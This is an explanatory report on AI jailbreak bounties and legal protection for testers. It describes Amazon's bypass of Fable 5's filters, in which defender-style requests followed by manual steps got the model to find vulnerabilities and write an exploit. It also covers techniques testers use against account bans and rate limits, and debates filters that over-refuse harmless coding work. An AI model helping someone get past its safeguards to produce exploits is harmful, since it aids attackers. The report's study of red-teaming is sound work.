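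A second report had far greater consequences. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also raised concerns. The next day the government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

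A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said the administration did not see other companies' models as threats because they fell short of Mythos.

Anthropic responded that the technique had not reached the abilities that set Mythos apart. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic sets its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it judged that Amazon's bypass fell within that margin. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it names the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the results.

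Katie Moussouris, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and now runs the consultancy Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She thought she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes requests that any defender might make, followed by several manual steps. In her view, this was not a bypass, and Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She notes that the colleagues who signed an open letter against the controls had not read the report. Their support shows how much defenders valued the model, but it is little evidence about the finding.

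Amazon's technique would probably not have won a bounty for universal jailbreaks, so its report is consistent with Anthropic's 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The government acted in response to a narrow bypass. A program that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives testers little reason to report narrow ones, and its results can't show how many narrow ones exist.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that the filter also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected to the filter and compared it with the prototype that refused too many harmless requests. Without a published refusal rate for Fable 5, we can't tell how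 similar the two are.

Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. A finding like Amazon's could now be reported to the HackerOne program for Fable 5, which accepts any potential cyber jailbreak. Anthropic's announcements mention no rewards, and no results appear to be public. Hackers may also find Fable 5 of limited use for bounty work, since Anthropic lists penetration testing and bug bounties among the activities its filters should block until it can verify who is asking. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5.1 in September and adjusted the safeguards again. The June results therefore describe an older system.

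### What an unclaimed bounty proves

When testers find no universal jailbreaks, the hours they spent can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often such jailbreaks would be found. The calculation here is this report's, not Anthropic's. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*T*. This gives a limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours for the prototype, based on 3,000 hours of testing, and one per 333 hours for Fable 5, based on 1,000 hours.

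The Fable 5 limit is loose even if the assumption holds. The public challenge in 2025 drew about 3,700 hours of attacks in a week. At the highest rate consistent with the bounty's results, the same effort against Fable 5 would produce about 11 universal jailbreaks. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are too few to show that.

The assumption is weak. Skill varies widely among participants. Most people in the public challenge never cleared the final level, and an hour of a beginner's time is not equivalent to an expert's. The success rate also changes as people learn. All four winners finished in the last two days, which would be surprising if success were equally likely at any moment. If the challenge had lasted five days, Anthropic could have reported thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak.

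Testers also stop when a bounty closes, while attackers can keep trying for as long as a released model is available. Public attackers outnumber invited testers, and some have goals that a $35,000 reward wouldn't satisfy. Experts broke the third system after the bounty participants had failed, which shows that success rates can differ between groups.

Some differences between the tests and real attacks favour the defender. Testers received feedback, had a description of the system in the prototype test, and did not risk a ban from Anthropic for trying, so a real attacker may need more hours to get the same result. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences, so the limits are best read as applying to the people who took part and the conditions they worked under.

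### Crowds and embedded evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a different form of outside scrutiny in *An update on independent evaluators*. It had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

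A crowd is better than a small team at showing what outsiders can do with the access they have. A successful attack is convincing no matter who finds it, because the company can run it again. Only four of the 339 people in the public challenge cleared every level, so a random six of them would probably have included none of those four. The six METR staff weren't chosen at random, but they still can't try as many different ideas as several hundred strangers competing for money.

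Embedded evaluators could investigate questions that a crowd can't, such as whether the filters that testers attacked are the ones customers get and run on all the traffic they should, and how the company counted its hours. They could also examine the reports that Anthropic disqualified. In the prototype test, outsiders ran into the programming error by chance, and readers have only Anthropic's explanation of why it didn't count. Someone with access to the code and logs could check that explanation and look for similar errors that no tester has triggered.

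## Are people who test AI systems protected from legal action?

Anthropic gave the METR staff working inside the company and the hackers invited to its jailbreak bounties permission to attack its models. Many people who test AI systems have no permission, and a company could use two US laws against them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Companies can sue under both laws, and some violations are crimes. Wilfully violating section 1201 for private financial gain is a crime, which might worry a hacker who hopes for a reward.

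Terms of service are a more everyday risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Midjourney prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. The terms let developers close a researcher's account or take legal action. The paper reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts over public-interest research, but it withheld most details to protect the people involved.

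The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too. A ban can also interrupt a researcher's other work on the same model. Much of the paper's evidence comes from informal discussions with people who went ahead with their research, so it leaves out those who were deterred by the risks.

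### The Justice Department's policy covers security

In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The department's definition of such research, which Longpre and colleagues quote, covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The word "safety" appears only in the condition on how the tester uses the results, so the tester must still be looking for a security flaw.

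The distinction between safety and security has legal consequences here. The hackers who extracted emails through Bard were plainly looking for a security flaw. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives Black users worse housing advice has found discrimination, and the policy may not cover that test. A jailbreak is harder to classify, for the reasons given earlier.

In HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (April 2024), Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, asked the department to protect good-faith AI tests for harms such as bias, toxic content and misinformation. The department's computer crime section had written to the US Copyright Office a day earlier in support of AI research, so at least part of the department was sympathetic. But Cohen was still waiting for further guidance in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out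 industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Even a broader policy would restrain only federal prosecutors, and companies could still sue.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years, the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already have one, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne supported the request in its *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) and asked for the protection to also cover research into discrimination and other harmful output.

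In a later comment, HackerOne pointed out that a model's owner might run a bias bounty while another company that hosts the model takes no part. A tester could then have permission from the owner but not the host.

The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, turned the exemption down in October 2024 on the Office's advice. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But it thought that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms. A company that dislikes a test can close the tester's account whether or not section 1201 applies. The Office also concluded that section 1201 probably does not prohibit the techniques that researchers had described:

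- **New accounts.** A researcher who signs up again after a ban still enters a valid password. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. Breaking into the login system could be.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who adds delays between requests is staying within the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. The Office thought that switching between internet addresses was probably not circumvention either, though it had little evidence on the point.
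- **Guardrails.** Section 1201 protects measures that require something from the user, such as a password, before they give access. Filters and safety training don't work like that, since a nearly unlimited range of ordinary prompts gets through. A jailbreak is a prompt too, and the system processes it like any other.

The Office also wanted evidence that section 1201 had deterred someone. Supporters cited a jailbreak study whose authors had restricted their tests of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, because of rate limits and account suspensions, but had not mentioned any fear of being sued. Supporters also cited Southen, who had opened new accounts and finished his work.

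Boucher, a tester who had lost access to his account on one platform, gave evidence closer to what the Office wanted. He wrote that learning about the DMCA had made him "extremely reluctant" to do similar tests again. But one person's reluctance is limited evidence, and if the Office is right about the law, much of his fear was misplaced.

NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the U.S. Copyright Office, disagreed about one technique. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention, and favoured an exemption. If the Office refused, NTIA wanted it to read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research, because biased output might itself be a security flaw. The Office declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand that exemption. The security exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's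 permission, and people testing a hosted chatbot against its owner's wishes have neither.

HackerOne welcomed the decision's reasoning, though not its result. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen wrote that the decision clearly states that jailbreaks and accounts opened after a ban do not violate section 1201. That overstates the decision, because the Copyright Office only found violations unlikely on the evidence it had, and NTIA's disagreement shows that another reading is possible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also celebrated the decision in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, but warned that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal and that some techniques may still violate the CFAA, which the Office was not interpreting.

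The U.S. Copyright Office suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to return with better evidence. The next round has begun, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026. The Office intends to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Security researchers would therefore keep their protection until October 2030.

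### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

With the law unsettled, HackerOne turned to its customers. On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can make to testers. It has offered a similar promise for conventional security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, since 2022. The older one defines good faith almost exactly as the Justice Department does, so it has the same gap. The AI version covers testing for unintended output, ways around safeguards and other problems with a model's behaviour. It has five main parts:

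- **Authorisation.** The company recognises good-faith AI research as authorised. This is probably the most important part legally, because a CFAA claim depends on a lack of authorisation.
- **No legal action.** The company will not take legal action over that research.
- **Terms of service.** The company grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms. Otherwise it could permit a test in one document and prohibit it in another.
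- **Third-party claims.** If someone else pursues a claim over authorised research, the company will support the researcher. HackerOne's announcement does not specify whether that means paying for a lawyer or merely confirming that the company allowed the test.
- **Ownership.** The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. An airline whose chatbot runs on another company's model can't give permission on the developer's behalf.

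HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard by default for all new programs, and customers must ask to have it removed. The AI version is off until a customer selects it, and then only HackerOne can turn it off. A new customer who keeps the default settings therefore protects people looking for ways to steal data through its chatbot, but perhaps not people testing the same chatbot for bias.

Neither safe harbor changes a program's scope, so a company could promise not to sue over jailbreaks and still refuse to pay for them. HackerOne recommends the AI version and suggests that researchers may prefer programs with safe harbor badges, but its launch announcement named no adopters of the AI version.

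The promise closely resembles the "legal safe harbor" that made up half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. That safe harbor also included authorisation, a promise not to sue, a limited waiver of the terms of service and some help against other people's lawsuits. HackerOne's guidance cites a related proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), as one of its models.

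The other half was a "technical safe harbor" against account suspension. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would have independent reviewers assess requests for access, hear appeals, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. HackerOne's announcement contains no promise about accounts. An exemption from the terms of service might give a suspended researcher an argument for reinstatement, but would not guarantee it. The omission is serious because suspension was the obstacle that the Copyright Office thought a change in the law could not remove. Longpre and colleagues had made the same point about legal safe harbors.

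A voluntary safe harbor also binds only the developer that adopts it. Prosecutors can still bring charges, though the developer's authorisation would presumably make a CFAA case harder to prove. People whose data a test exposes can still sue the tester. Authorisation would not help with material that is illegal to create for any purpose, which in some places includes certain AI-generated images. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance for such tests and, where appropriate, protect testers by law.

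### Who decides what counts as good faith?

All these promises depend on the tester acting in good faith, so it matters who decides whether they did. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that companies not decide this alone. They criticised Meta and Anthropic for reserving "final and sole discretion", which would let a company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

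Under HackerOne's guidance, companies and researchers should try to reach agreement and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. Companies also may not remove protection retroactively. But the guidance does not name anyone to settle a dispute, and AI testing has fewer agreed practices than conventional security research. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers differed widely on when to warn a company before publishing and whether to release their prompts.

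Under its May 2026 bounty policy on HackerOne, Anthropic will not take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It generally presumes good faith for people who follow them. Companies select HackerOne's two safe harbors separately from writing their policies, so this wording does not show whether Anthropic has adopted either one.

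| | HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Anthropic's bounty policy, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Good-faith testing of AI systems | Any unwanted model behaviour | Flaws in infrastructure and code |
| Promise not to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research counts as authorised | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Waiver of terms of service | Limited | Limited to the research | Not stated |
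| Help against third-party claims | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Judge of good faith | Both sides, guided by best practices | Not the company alone | Anthropic |
| Protection from suspension | Not in the announcement | Yes | Not stated |

The bounty policy probably doesn't legally protect people who jailbreak Claude without an invitation, because Anthropic promises protection only for research that follows the policy, and jailbreaks are out of scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which applies outside the bounty, also excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Yet Anthropic invites people in both documents to report jailbreaks by email. It could fix this fairly easily by extending its promise of protection to anyone who reports a jailbreak this way.

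Companies have reasons to want control over testing and disclosure. A request for weapons instructions looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or an attacker, and an attacker who is caught can claim to have been doing research. Publishing a flaw too early can also harm customers. Anthropic gives this as its reason for asking researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw until it gives written permission.

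Longpre and colleagues respond to the first worry by arguing that a safe harbor would judge researchers by what they had done. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose protection, so attackers would be no safer than before. This is a good answer about lawsuits, which come after the event. It is less convincing about account suspensions, which companies use to stop misuse while it is happening, because a later finding of bad faith would come too late to prevent an attack.

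For account access, the researchers therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits vet people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But vetting favours people with institutional connections, which an artist like Southen or a freelance hacker may lack. The researchers' alternative, a transparent appeals process, would probably serve outsiders better, although they would lose access while waiting for a decision.

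Early disclosure is less disputed. Longpre and colleagues also want researchers to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Its bounty policy refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline of its own for giving permission, so a researcher could wait indefinitely.

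OpenAI extended its safe harbor to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues still found the limits of that protection unclear. OpenAI also recruits outside red teamers through an application process, but it decides which of them to use, and CyberScoop reports that some may work as few as five to ten hours a year.

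### Reporting one flaw to several companies

A tester who is safe from a lawsuit still has to find the right place to send a report, and the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Anthropic asks people to report it separately to each affected company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and sorted flaws into incompatible categories. Only three systems, including Anthropic's HackerOne form, accepted anonymous reports, which would appeal to someone worried about legal trouble.

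The researchers built an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 experts, including two from HackerOne. It accepts every kind of AI flaw, so reporters don't first have to decide whether a bias problem or a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability. The form has six required fields and adds questions depending on the answers. It can send one report to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases. Reporters who want to control who receives the report can download it and send it themselves.

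FLARE-AI makes reporting easier but can't guarantee that a company won't sue. Sending one report to many recipients could even break a company's confidentiality rules. Anthropic, for example, lets researchers tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' products, but also sending a report about Claude to a public incident database might not be allowed. Reporters would need to check each company's terms before choosing recipients.

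Testers also need to be careful with evidence, because sending an image of child sexual abuse may be a crime even if they want to get a model fixed. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on such material, and FLARE-AI adds its own guidance.

Companies that receive reports may also lack legal protection when they pass them on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave organisations broad protection when they share information for cybersecurity purposes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that existing protections may not extend to problems such as bias and toxic output. In its 2024 letter, HackerOne asked the Justice Department to adapt the rules on sharing security information to cover these problems. Until that happens, a company that learns of bias in a rival's model may have less legal protection for passing on the report than it would if the report concerned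 a data leak.
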